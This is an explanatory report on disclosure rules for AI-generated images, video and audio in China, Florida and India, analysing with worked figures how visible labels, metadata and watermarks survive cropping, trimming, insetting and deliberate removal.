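# How disclosure rules for AI-generated media hold up under cropping, remixing and deliberate removal

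## What a disclosure specification is, and what happens to media after publication

Generative AI systems now produce pictures, video and speech that people struggle to tell from recordings of real events. Governments and companies have responded with rules that require disclosure when AI made or altered the material. A disclosure specification is the technical part of such a rule. It sets the notice's form, who attaches it and where, and sometimes how much handling it must withstand. China's mandatory national standard, translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, took effect on 1 September 2025. In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary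 code to help companies meet them.

These rules deal with the company that offers the AI system (the provider), the person or body that publishes its output (the deployer), and the service on which that output circulates (the platform). Under the AI Act, providers must mark outputs so that machines can detect them, and deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would pass as authentic.

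*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes a pipeline from creation to publication to consumption. In practice, circulation is less orderly, because a viewer who downloads a picture, trims it and posts it again becomes a publisher too. The original provider has no control over what that person's software does to the file.

### Four ways to disclose, in one picture

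An image made with Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can carry a small visible mark, a signed record inside the file and an invisible signal in the pixels. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*, Google made the visible mark optional in August 2026, except in countries whose law requires one, but still includes the record and the signal in every file. The pixels may also contain unintended statistical traces of how the model generated them.

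A visible label is a notice, placed on the content or beside it, that people can see or hear without special equipment. It can be a logo, a line of text or a spoken sentence at the start of a voice clip. Providers add labels when the content is generated, deployers add them before publishing, and platforms overlay them on posts in their own interface. A platform's overlay is not part of the file, so a downloaded copy does not include it.

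Metadata is descriptive data stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. Plain metadata is just a filled-in field. The photo metadata standards maintained by the IPTC, a press industry body, include a field that records whether an image is original, edited or computer-generated. Fritz (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, that anyone with basic tools can delete or rewrite that field.

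Signed metadata closes part of that gap. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and is known publicly as Content Credentials. When Gemini finishes the image of the flooded street, the software writes a statement that AI generated it and computes a hash, a short string that changes if the image does. It then signs both with a private key that only the signer holds. C2PA calls this signed record a manifest. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own manifest, so the file accumulates a history. To check the file, software recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the signer's public key and looks the signer up on a list of trusted issuers. Cameras can sign photographs in the same way, so a manifest does not by itself mean that AI made the image.

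The third mark on the picture is a watermark, an imperceptible signal in the pixels or sound samples themselves. People also use the word for visible marks. Google's setting for its visible logo is called "Media Watermark", and NIST calls such marks "overt" watermarks. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), the EU's voluntary code, reserves the word in its glossary for signals that people cannot perceive and that can still be recovered after the content changes.

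A watermarking system has an embedder, a secret key and a detector. The key determines where and how the embedder alters the content, and the detector uses the same key or a related one to check for the expected pattern. Some schemes alter a finished picture, while others put the pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts, so no unmarked original exists. The signal may show only that a watermark is present, or it may also carry a short message such as a model identifier. A longer message leaves less room for the repetition that protects the signal against damage.

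Usually the provider embeds the watermark, and only someone with the matching detector can read it. Google's watermark is SynthID. OpenAI puts both SynthID and C2PA metadata in its images, reasoning that metadata can hold more information while a watermark can last through changes such as screenshots.

A forensic detector is a classifier, typically a neural network trained on large sets of real and AI-made images, that estimates from noise patterns and similar traces whether a picture is AI-generated. It does not need anyone to mark the picture beforehand, so platforms, newsrooms and regulators run such detectors on content that its maker did not mark or that has lost its marks.

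Fingerprinting is a different technique, in which the provider stores a compact description of each output and later compares suspect files with the stored descriptions. This can match even an altered copy. Fritz also uses "fingerprint" for the traces that a model leaves in its output, which forensic detection relies on. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, divides the field differently. Its *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025) groups watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context annotations as "attribution measures" and treats AI classifiers as a separate kind of intervention.

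### Two kinds of detection error

Watermark detectors and forensic detectors both compare a score with a threshold, and both make mistakes. A false positive is content the detector flags but should have passed, such as a real photograph of a flood. A false negative is content it passes but should have flagged. What counts as an error depends on the tool. If another company's model generated the picture of the flooded street without a SynthID mark, a SynthID detector that finds nothing is correct, but a forensic detector that passes the picture has made an error.

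Even a low false positive rate, the share of real content that a detector wrongly flags, can make most of its flags wrong when AI-generated content is rare. Suppose a platform receives a million images, 1% of them AI-generated, and its detector misses 10% of the AI images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It correctly flags 9,000 AI images and wrongly flags 9,900 real ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 20% of the images were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 180,000 correctly and 8,000 wrongly, and only about 4% of its flags would be wrong. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false positive rate and an estimate of how much of the content is AI-generated.

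### What people and software do to a file

The mildest changes come from ordinary handling, with no intent to hide anything. A platform shrinks and compresses the picture of the flooded street on upload, a messaging app converts its format, or a viewer takes a screenshot. Compression discards fine detail that the eye hardly notices, and an imperceptible watermark has to use much the same detail. Fritz notes that many hosting services also discard metadata to save space or protect privacy. A screenshot creates a new file from the pixels on the display, so it keeps any visible label in the picture and whatever the display preserves of the watermark, but loses the old file's metadata. Photographing the screen, or playing a voice clip through a speaker and recording it again, goes further by taking the content out of digital form and back. Engineers call this the analogue hole.

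Bontcheva and colleagues distinguish edits that change pixel values, such as raising the contrast, from edits that move pixels, such as mirroring, rotating and resizing. After an edit that moves pixels, a detector that looks for its pattern at certain positions must first find the new positions.

People who reuse media keep part of it or set it inside something else. An editor crops the landscape picture to a vertical one for phones. A broadcaster shows it as an inset in the corner of a studio shot, and a video maker cuts four seconds of AI footage into a minute of camera footage. The last two produce mixed content, part captured by people and part generated by AI. Whether a visible label survives depends on where the cut falls. Whether a watermark survives depends on how much of its signal is in the portion kept, and whether the new file has a manifest depends on whether the editing program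 writes one. Trimming can also remove a disclosure, since a spoken notice at the start of a recording is missing from any clip that begins after it.

Bontcheva and colleagues list cropping with compression among typical processing operations. That grouping makes sense for watermarks, because both operations damage the signal. It makes less sense for visible labels, because a single crop can remove a corner label completely, while ordinary compression leaves it in place.

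An adversary may try to remove a mark or forge one. NIST calls a mark robust if it withstands innocent changes and secure if it withstands malicious ones. A removal attack makes a mark unreadable while keeping the content usable. One such attack, regeneration, passes a picture through another generative model that redraws it nearly unchanged. A forgery attack places a valid-looking mark on content that should not carry it. For example, forging an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph of a flood gives people a reason to dismiss the photograph. An attacker can also try to recover the secret key, which would make both removal and forgery possible.

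These attacks are easier for someone who knows the algorithm, has access to the detector, or has a collection of marked images to learn from. Fritz recommends the usual rule of computer security, that a scheme should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Making a watermark harder to remove can also make it easier to abuse, because a mark that tolerates many edits remains valid on a picture that someone has quietly changed. Fritz suggests running a strict version for secure verification alongside a tolerant one for general detection.

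The reason for an edit is not always clear from the edit itself. For example, a designer who needs a square picture and a fraudster who wants to remove the label may make exactly the same crop.

### Four questions inside the word "survive"

Engineers and legislators both talk about marks that "survive," but the word can refer to at least four separate conditions, and a mark may meet one without meeting another.

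Checking whether a mark is still there requires only the file. A screenshot, for example, does not contain the manifest but does keep a label in the pixels.

A disclosure may be present but unreadable. A label on a thumbnail may be too small to make out, and a machine-readable mark requires a compatible reader. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that other companies have begun to adopt SynthID but that Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools. OpenAI's checker likewise looks for signals from OpenAI products. A person with a suspect image may therefore have to use both companies' checkers, even if the companies use the same watermark technology. Gemini's support for Content Credentials is also limited to version 2.2 and later, and excludes manifests that an app has stored remotely instead of in the file.

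A failed reading is easy to misinterpret because it shows only that the detector found no watermark. Google tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the image. But it acknowledges on the same page that detection can fail after many alterations, and that very simple pictures and very small edits may not carry a detectable mark.

A visible label needs no checking, but a watermark or manifest reaches the public only if a platform checks the upload and shows the result, or if a viewer becomes suspicious enough to look. In Gemini, that means signing in, uploading the file and asking, with a limit of roughly ten image checks in any 24 hours. A signal can therefore be intact and readable in every copy of the flooded street and still inform almost nobody who scrolls past.

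A disclosure that stays attached to its media may still be inaccurate. A valid signature establishes who signed a statement and that nobody has altered the sealed content since, but not that the statement was correct. C2PA does not require anyone to verify the facts that a manifest records. Reuse can also make an accurate statement misleading. If AI replaces the sky in a real street photograph, the note "edited with AI" is accurate for the whole picture. If a newspaper then crops out the sky but keeps the note, the note is attached to an image that came entirely from a camera. Google describes a positive SynthID result as meaning that AI made or edited "all or part" of the item, which allows for partial AI content but does not identify the part. Even an accurate mark has limits, because a legitimate picture misleads readers when someone presents it out of context, as NIST observes.

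### Fixed dimensions and required performance

Lawmakers can write a specification in two ways. One is a fixed-geometry rule, which sets a label's size, position or duration as a number. China's standard requires label text at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels when that side is 1,080 pixels. India drafted a similar rule, requiring a label to cover 10% of the area, but later abandoned it. Anyone can check compliance by measuring the label, and a provider knows in advance whether it has complied. But the number applies to the picture as the provider or deployer releases it, and doesn't set a minimum for how much someone would have to crop to remove the label.

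A performance rule names changes and requires the mark to remain detectable after them. The EU code takes this approach. Checking compliance then requires an experiment, and Fritz outlines one for watermarks. The tester compresses the marked images at JPEG quality 75 and again at 50, blurs them, resizes them, and crops them to the central 80%. After each step, the tester remeasures how many marks the detector finds and how many unmarked images it wrongly flags.

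A rule requiring watermarks to survive editing has to define its tests precisely. A crop to "the central 80%" could mean 80% of the area, or 80% of each side, which keeps just 64% of the area. The rule also needs a pass threshold and a maximum false positive rate, because a detector that flagged every image would find every watermark. Without those figures, two companies can run the same tests, get very different results and both report that their watermarks are robust.

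## China's rule that label text be at least 5% of the shortest side

China regulates AI labels through two documents that took effect on 1 September 2025. The Labeling Measures, which AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces in English, assign duties to AI providers, platforms, app stores and users. The national standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the form of the labels, including some numerical requirements. The prefix "GB" means the standard is mandatory, unlike recommended standards, which are marked "GB/T". Geopolitechs describes mandatory standards as having almost the authority of law, and the Measures require providers to follow them when labeling.

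Services whose output could confuse or mislead the public must add a visible label. The standard's typical cases include face swapping, voice imitation, and generators that turn text into pictures or video.

### Wording, position and height

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) requires every picture label to include "AI" or 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), together with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. The shortest label that complies therefore has four characters, such as AI生成, although the sample picture in the standard has an eight-character label in its lower right corner.

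The label must be at an edge or in a corner, in a legible typeface, with text at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. If the picture is not rectangular, the provider uses the shortest side of the smallest rectangle that contains it. The standard does not define "height" further. In most typefaces a capital A is noticeably shorter than a Chinese character of the same type size, so a provider that measures by the A has to use larger type than one that measures by 生.

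A video label follows the same rules on wording, position and height. It must also appear at the start of the video and stay on screen for at least 2 seconds at normal playback speed. Providers may repeat it in the middle or at the end.

For audio, the provider can choose between a spoken notice and a rhythm of tones that spells "AI" in Morse code: short long, a pause, then short short. Without the pause, the same four tones are Morse for the letter L. A spoken notice must be at normal speed, which the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute, so the four-character version lasts between 1.5 and 2 seconds. Providers may place either kind at the beginning, at the end or in the middle. An opening notice comes before the generated sound starts and a closing notice comes after it stops, so someone can trim off either one without losing any of the speech.

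### The same label after a crop, an inset and a clip

If the picture of the flooded street is 1920 by 1080 pixels, the label text must be at least 54 pixels high. Chinese characters fill a square, so at that height 生成 is about 108 pixels wide, and the narrower A and I together add roughly another 54. The whole label, AI生成, is then about 162 by 54 pixels, or 0.4% of the picture. The eight-character version in the standard's sample would cover 1.1%.

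To remove a label from the bottom corner of a landscape frame 1,080 pixels high, an editor has to cut off the 54 rows that contain the text and any margin beneath them, a little more than 5% of the height. Cropping from the side would remove more of the picture, at least 8% of the width. Portrait frames need a smaller crop. The shortest side of a frame 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high is still 1,080, so the text is again 54 pixels high, but those rows are only 2.8% of the height.

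An editor can also remove the label accidentally. Cropping the landscape frame to a vertical phone format keeps all 1,080 rows but only about 608 of the 1,920 columns. If the editor keeps the centre, any label in a corner disappears. A label in the middle of the bottom edge would survive, and the standard permits that position, but it does not discourage providers from using the corners.

Shrinking the whole picture leaves the label at 5% of the height, although the text may become too small to read. The proportion falls when someone places the picture inside a larger one. Suppose a video maker shrinks the flooded street to a third of its width and height and insets it in another 1080-line video. The label text is now 18 pixels high, or 1.7% of the new frame's height. On a phone 7 centimetres wide, held upright, a landscape video is about 39 millimetres tall, so the original label would be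 2 millimetres high and the inset copy about 0.7 millimetres.

Trimming a video can also remove its label, because the compulsory opening label can end after 2 seconds. A 15-second clip cut at random from a 60-second video can start at any moment between 0 and 45 seconds. It includes part of the label only if it starts within the first 2 seconds, which has a 2/45 chance, or about 4%. Those clips show one second of the label on average. For a ten-minute video, the chance falls to 2/585, or about 0.3%.

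The optional repeats greatly change these odds. A 15-second clip can catch a 2-second label in the middle of the video by starting up to 15 seconds before it or while it is showing, so the window for starting the clip is 17 seconds instead of 2.

| Where 2-second labels appear in a 60-second video | Random 15-second clips that show any part of a label |
|---|---|
| Opening only (the legal minimum) | 4% |
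| Opening and end | 9% |
| Opening and middle | 42% |
| Opening, middle and end | 47% |

People do not choose clips at random, and someone who skips to the wave hitting the street loses the label in the first 15 seconds. A newer rule has required AI-made micro-dramas to carry a notice in a prominent place in every episode since 1 September 2026, according to *中國9月起施行新規* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The notice should therefore remain when a viewer reposts a whole episode.

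### The "AIGC" field

Besides the visible label, providers must write a hidden one into the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field holds a line of text that records whether AI made the content, which company generated it, and that company's unique number for the item. It also has entries for the platform that circulates the file and the platform's own number. The provider initially fills in these platform entries with its own details.

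A file may hold only one such record, which has room for only one provider and one platform. If a picture passes through three platforms, the record cannot list them all, whereas a C2PA history could. The standard reserves two optional entries where a provider or platform can store information that protects the AIGC record, such as a digital signature. Without that protection, the record is as easy to rewrite as any plain metadata. With it, a checker can detect changes to the record, but not its removal along with the rest of the metadata.

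Watermarks would fill part of this gap, but the standard permits them without requiring them, as an appendix notes, and the Measures only encourage providers to use them. The compulsory marks on the picture of the flooded street are therefore a line of text at its edge and a metadata field in the file, and a screenshot of the upper part of the picture contains neither.

### What platforms must do with an upload

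The Measures rely on platforms to put a notice back when a file arrives without one. The platform has to check the metadata of each upload, and what it tells viewers depends on the evidence it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must place a prominent notice around the post that tells viewers so.
- If the metadata contains no such label but the uploader declares AI content, the notice tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated.
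- If there is no metadata label and no declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, the notice tells viewers that it suspects AI generation.

In all three cases the platform must also add its own details to the file's metadata. The AIGC field is set to 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated and 3 for suspected. A screenshot that lost its original record can therefore get a new one when someone posts it, if the uploader declares it as AI-generated or the platform detects it.

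Users must declare AI content when they post it and use the platform's labelling function. If they don't, labelling depends on the platform detecting the content, and the Measures set no detection rate or false positive rate for platforms to meet.

The Measures normally require a visible label in files that users download or export, but a provider may supply a version without it on request. The service agreement must first make clear that the user takes on the duty to label, and the provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. A designer could use this exception to get a clean picture for a poster that will have its own notice. The exception covers only the visible label, so the AIGC metadata field must stay in the file. If the picture turns up without its metadata a year later, the provider may no longer have the log that would connect it to the user who asked for it.

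The Measures bar any person or organisation from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing a label, and from supplying tools or services that help others do so. They do not define "maliciously", although a crop made innocently and one made to deceive can produce identical files. They leave penalties to existing laws and to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities.

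### Label removal for a few yuan

In June 2026 the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested how platforms handle people who ignore the ban. For *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026), its reporter generated several sets of pictures of handmade jewellery with AI and posted them on a number of social platforms without declaring that they were AI-generated. Every platform labelled the originals as AI-generated within ten minutes. When the reporter processed the same pictures with label-removal tools and posted them again, no AI notice appeared. A picture with a visible AI label also went unflagged after processing. Within days, people were asking the invented jewellery brand how to buy the earrings.

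Sellers openly offered such tools on second-hand marketplaces, mostly for 1 to 10 yuan, although the Measures forbid supplying them. The test used only one kind of picture and a few tools, so it was too small to establish a removal rate. It does show that the platforms could recognise these pictures when unaltered, and that a buyer with no technical skill could stop the platforms from recognising them.

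Experts the newspaper interviewed blamed the economics of screening. Routine checks look mainly at metadata, they said, because analysing the pixels of every upload would be expensive and would slow posting. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, called the tools a low-grade attack that would leave a genuine invisible watermark intact. This is his engineering judgement, not a result of the test, and under the Chinese rules such a watermark is present only if the provider has chosen to add one.

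### Enforcement since September 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, acted against apps less than three months after the rules took effect. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported that regulators summoned the operators of a batch of apps, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the failures. Some providers had added no visible label or had left it out of exported files, and some had not written the metadata record or had put it in the wrong place. Some platforms had not checked uploads for metadata labels or had given users no way to declare AI content. None of the listed failures concerned text size, so the regulator was still dealing with labels that were missing altogether.

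In February 2026 the authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). On 28 April, Reuters reported, the CAC ordered three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, to comply with the labelling rules. It also warned and penalised those responsible, but gave no details. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) adds that the regulator cited breaches of the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI as well as the labelling provisions. The labelling Measures contain no penalties of their own, so in practice they are enforced alongside other laws.

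Courts have started to consider labels too. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had spread AI-generated videos falsely claiming that a livestreaming host who had died had depended on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the court found that the user had neither labelled the videos as AI-generated nor cited sources, and ordered an apology and compensation. The case was about defamation, but the missing label counted against the user.

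The CAC's general campaign against AI misuse has produced much larger numbers, but they are not labelling figures. By 2 September 2026, its second phase had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so a removed item may have been correctly labelled.

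The figures closest to a measure of compliance concern short videos. A CAC notice of 10 July, published in Xinhua's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), covers about two months of work on content labels, during which the main platforms removed 241,000 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. These rules also cover staged fiction, and the offenders named in the notice include people who acted out the hardships of delivery riders without telling viewers that the scenes were invented. The notice doesn't separate corrections to AI videos from corrections to ordinary performances, or give the number of videos that platforms checked. The figures therefore show that many labels were missing or wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

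### Florida's 4% rule for political advertisements

Florida also sets a minimum size for AI notices as a share of the picture, but only for some political advertisements. Its law applies when an advertisement uses generative AI to depict a real person doing something that never happened, and the maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. The advertisement must carry the sentence "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)." On television or in video, the disclaimer must be "clearly readable throughout the communication" and occupy at least 4% of the vertical picture height.

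On the 1920 by 1080 frame, Florida's 4% minimum is 43 pixels and China's 5% minimum is 54. On a 1080 by 1920 portrait video, Florida's minimum rises to 77 pixels while China's stays at 54, because Florida measures the vertical side and China the shortest one. China's 5% also applies to the height of the text, while Florida's 4% applies to the height of the whole disclaimer, so a sponsor could arguably meet it with two lines of smaller type, as long as they remained readable.

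Florida's requirement that the disclaimer appear throughout the advertisement makes the larger difference. A random 15-second clip always includes the disclaimer, whereas under the Chinese minimum the chance of including the label is 4%. Florida's rule does no better against cropping. An editor can remove a one-line disclaimer from every frame of a landscape video by cutting off a strip slightly more than 4% high. If the video is shrunk to a one-third inset, the disclaimer is about 14 pixels high, or 1.3% of the new frame's height.

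Cropping can reduce the long sentence to an unclear fragment, a problem that AI生成 does not have. At 84 characters in 43-pixel type, the sentence would be about 1,800 pixels wide, nearly the full width of the landscape frame. If someone crops the advertisement for phones to the central 608 columns, about a third of the sentence remains, roughly the words "with the use of generative". A viewer would see that the video once had a notice but might not understand what it was about.

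Florida's companion bill makes it a first-degree misdemeanor to pay for, sponsor or approve an advertisement without the required disclaimer, according to the Florida Senate's analysis. China's ban on malicious removal, by contrast, applies to anyone who handles the file afterwards.

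## India's 10% area rule, its withdrawal and the proposal for continuous labels

In October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proposed requiring a label that covered at least a tenth of the picture. The rules that took effect in February 2026 dropped that minimum and instead required the label to be prominent. In April 2026 the ministry proposed that the label stay on screen for as long as the content runs, but it does not appear to have adopted that change.

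All three versions amend India's Information Technology Rules of 2021, which bind "intermediaries", the legal term for platforms and other online services that handle other people's content. An intermediary that breaks the rules risks losing safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what its users post.

### The draft of October 2025

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) applied to any information that a computer had created or altered so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". A service whose tools could produce such material had to attach a prominent label or a permanent identifier that people could see or hear. The label or identifier had to cover at least 10% of the "surface area of the visual display" or, for audio, come during the first 10% of the recording. The service could not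 enable anyone to change, suppress or remove it. Large social media platforms also had to ask users whether an upload was synthetic, check the answer with automated tools or other means, and label the upload if either the answer or the check showed it was synthetic.

China's standard sets the label's wording, text height and position, which must be at an edge or in a corner. India's draft set the label's area and left those choices to the service, provided that people could immediately recognise the content as synthetic. It did not specify how long a label had to appear in a video, or whether "visual display" meant the picture or the screen showing it.

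The audio rule was also ambiguous about whether the notice had to fill the first tenth of a recording or only fall within it. In a ten-minute recording, filling that tenth would mean repeating a short phrase for a full minute instead of saying it once. In a five-second voice message, the first tenth lasts half a second, which is too short to say "AI-generated" at normal speed.

The draft does not explain why the ministry chose 10%. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, its explanatory note justified the amendments by citing the growing misuse of technology to make deepfakes and other synthetic media. That is a reason to require labels, but not to choose 10% over 5%. The Election Commission of India reportedly used the same 10% in an advisory that October, but this is not evidence that the threshold works. Neither the draft nor the public response quoted most fully below cites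 any test of how large a label must be before viewers notice it.

### Objections from industry and from WITNESS

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), which represents social media and other internet companies, told the ministry that the draft was "unimplementable". Aryan reports in *AI content norms unimplementable* that its main complaint was about scope. The definition would have covered a colour-corrected photograph or a voice recording with the noise removed, because each is altered by computer and looks or sounds authentic, although neither misleads anyone. IAMAI also argued that existing law already dealt with harmful synthetic content, and that labels were "premature" because the technology for them was not yet reliable, interoperable or protective of privacy. Aryan does not report any IAMAI objection to the 10% figure.

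Other trade groups, including Nasscom, which represents the Indian software industry, and BSA, which represents software companies internationally, objected to prescriptive labelling. They asked for a more flexible and internationally consistent approach, according to BABL AI's *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content* (2025), which relays a report in *The Economic Times*.

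WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, made the most direct criticism of the 10% figure. In its submission to the ministry, WITNESS (2025) called the overlay "impractical, inaccessible, and incompatible with existing global standards". It thought combining a broad definition with a large label would stigmatise ordinary uses of AI, such as captioning and translation, and would burden independent journalists and creators with few resources the most. It also doubted that a large overlay would help viewers understand what they were seeing.

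WITNESS proposed a visible notice suited to its context, such as a marker at the start or a notice accompanying the content, together with tamper-evident metadata, a watermark or a fingerprint. Trimming or downloading would remove the visible notice more easily than the overlay it was meant to replace. WITNESS was relying on the machine-readable signals to survive reuse, so its proposal depends on platforms reading them and showing them to people.

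### The rules of February 2026

The ministry notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The law firm Freshfields notes that the rules replaced the 10% requirement with a duty to label synthetic content "clearly and prominently". For audio, a disclosure must come before the content, according to the legal publisher SCC Online (2026).

The definition is also narrower. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, it covers only audio or visual content that appears real and shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to take for real. It excludes text on its own and routine edits such as colour correction.

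Large platforms still have to obtain a declaration from the uploader and verify it before the content goes live. The ministry also cut the deadline for taking down unlawful content after a court or government order to three hours, and the deadline for acting on complaints about intimate imagery to two hours.

The rules back up the visible label with "permanent metadata" or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomed the end of the 10% rule but found this backup weak. The rules do not name an open standard or require a signature, so each company can invent its own scheme, and a checker may be unable to tell whether somebody has rewritten the record. The identifier points to the service that processed the content but does not describe what the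 AI did to it. WITNESS also objected that the obligations fall in practice on platforms. The wording might be broad enough to reach AI developers, but the law is built around intermediaries.

An audio label is easier to remove under the new wording than under one reading of the old, which required the notice to run over the first tenth of a recording. Trimming off that notice would also remove a tenth of the speech, but a disclosure placed before the speech can be cut without losing any of it, like an opening notice under China's standard.

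For pictures, the effect of dropping the number depends on how much protection 10% of the area would have given against cropping.

### Why area does not settle the cost of a crop

Crop loss is the smallest share of a picture that someone must cut away to remove its label. A crop keeps one upright rectangle, so a crop that contains no part of the label must lie entirely above it, below it or to one side of it. The largest such crop is therefore a strip that runs the full width or full height of the frame.

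Suppose a label has height *h* and width *w*, both measured as shares of the frame, and sits in the bottom right corner. The strip above it contains 1 − *h* of the picture and the strip to its left contains 1 − *w*. An editor who wants to lose as little as possible keeps the larger strip, so:

- area = *h* × *w*
- crop cost = the smaller of *h* and *w*

The smallest crop that removes a corner label covering 10% of the picture takes away between 10% and 31.6% of the picture, depending on the label's shape. The loss is smallest for a banner across the full width, which takes up 10% of the height. It is largest for a box with the same proportions as the frame, which takes up 31.6% (√0.1) of both the width and the height.

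Moving the label away from the edge forces an editor to crop out more of the picture to remove it. If the same box sits in the centre, each of the four strips around it contains only (1 − 0.316) / 2, or 34.2%, of the picture. The editor can keep one strip and loses the other 65.8%, which is the largest loss that any single rectangular label of this area can force.

A tenth of the 1920 by 1080 picture of the flooded street is 207,360 pixels. The table compares ways of using that area against China's minimum label, the four characters AI生成 in text 54 pixels high. The last column covers the case of an editor who crops the picture to its central 608 pixels of width to fit a phone, without trying to remove the label.

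| Label | Area covered | Crop cost | Largest piece without a label | After a central phone crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner along the bottom, 1920 × 108 | 10% | 10% | 1920 × 972 | Middle third of the banner remains |
| Banner across the middle, 1920 × 108 | 10% | 55% | 1920 × 486 | Middle third of the banner remains |
| Corner box, 607 × 342 | 10% | 31.6% | 1920 × 738 | Lost |
| Centred box, 607 × 342 | 10% | 65.8% | 656 × 1080 | Whole box remains |
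| China's minimum label in a corner, 162 × 54 | 0.4% | 5% | 1920 × 1026 | Lost |
| 24 copies of that label, in six rows of four | 10% | 87% | 254 × 1080 | 12 copies remain |

Under a 10% rule, cropping out a rectangular label always removes at least 10% of the picture. But a provider that wanted to spoil its pictures as little as possible would choose the bottom banner, which is also the easiest to cut off. The banner covers about 24 times as much of the picture as China's minimum label, but cropping it out removes only twice as much. The label's position affects how much is lost far more than its size does. If China's small label were in the centre, cropping it out would remove 52.5% of the picture, well above the share lost with India's corner box, but the Chinese standard requires the label to be at an edge or a corner.

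A provider might have met the 10% rule without covering any of the picture, by adding a 120-row strip beneath a 1,080-row image. The strip would make up a tenth of the enlarged image, and cropping it off would restore the original exactly. The draft required the notice to be "on or within" the content, and it is debatable whether an added strip meets that requirement.

The label designs that resist cropping cover more important parts of the picture. In the image of the flooded street, a banner along the bottom hides some water. The corner box could hide a parked car or a doorway, and the centred box covers the middle of the scene, where the people probably are. An opaque box there would make the picture useless for most purposes, so a provider would be tempted to make it nearly transparent, but then the label would be harder to read.

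Repeating a small label across a picture avoids hiding any one large area. With 24 copies spread evenly, the largest piece without a label is a column 254 pixels wide, so an editor would have to cut away 87% of the picture to crop out every label. Stock photo agencies put similar patterns on their previews for that reason. The pattern covers only a tenth of the picture, but some of the lettering will fall on faces or the sky, and few people would want to publish an image that looked like an unpaid-for preview.

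Crop cost is calculated for an editor who wants to keep as much of the picture as possible, but often the editor doesn't. A phone-format crop discards about 68% of a landscape frame anyway, which is more than the crop cost of the centred box. If the subject stands at the left of the street, the editor keeps the left-hand 608 columns, and the crop removes the whole box, which starts at about column 656.

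A larger label does help when someone shrinks the whole picture into another one. At a third of the original width and height, the 108-row banner takes up 36 rows of a 1080-line frame, enough for text about twice as tall as China's label, which shrinks to 18 pixels. So a large label protects legibility better than it protects against cropping.

### The April 2026 proposal

The February rules required "prominent visibility" but did not specify for how long. On 21 April 2026, two months after the rules took effect, the ministry proposed replacing that phrase with "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content". ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) describes the proposal as a late addition to a package of amendments that had been open for comment since 30 March. The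 ministry extended the comment deadline from 29 April to 7 May so that people could respond to the new text.

Officials gave two reasons, according to DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels*. They considered compliance with the February wording unsatisfactory and were concerned about viewers who start watching partway through. In their example, a five-minute AI video has a label in the first five seconds, and a viewer who joins at the two-minute mark would miss the label.

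The example supports the second reason better than the first. Someone who joins that video at a random moment has a 5 in 300 chance (under 2%) of seeing the label. But a provider that showed a large, clear label for five seconds could argue that it had complied, because the February text set no duration. DT Next reports no compliance figures, so it is unclear how many services left labels out and how many read the rule in their own favour.

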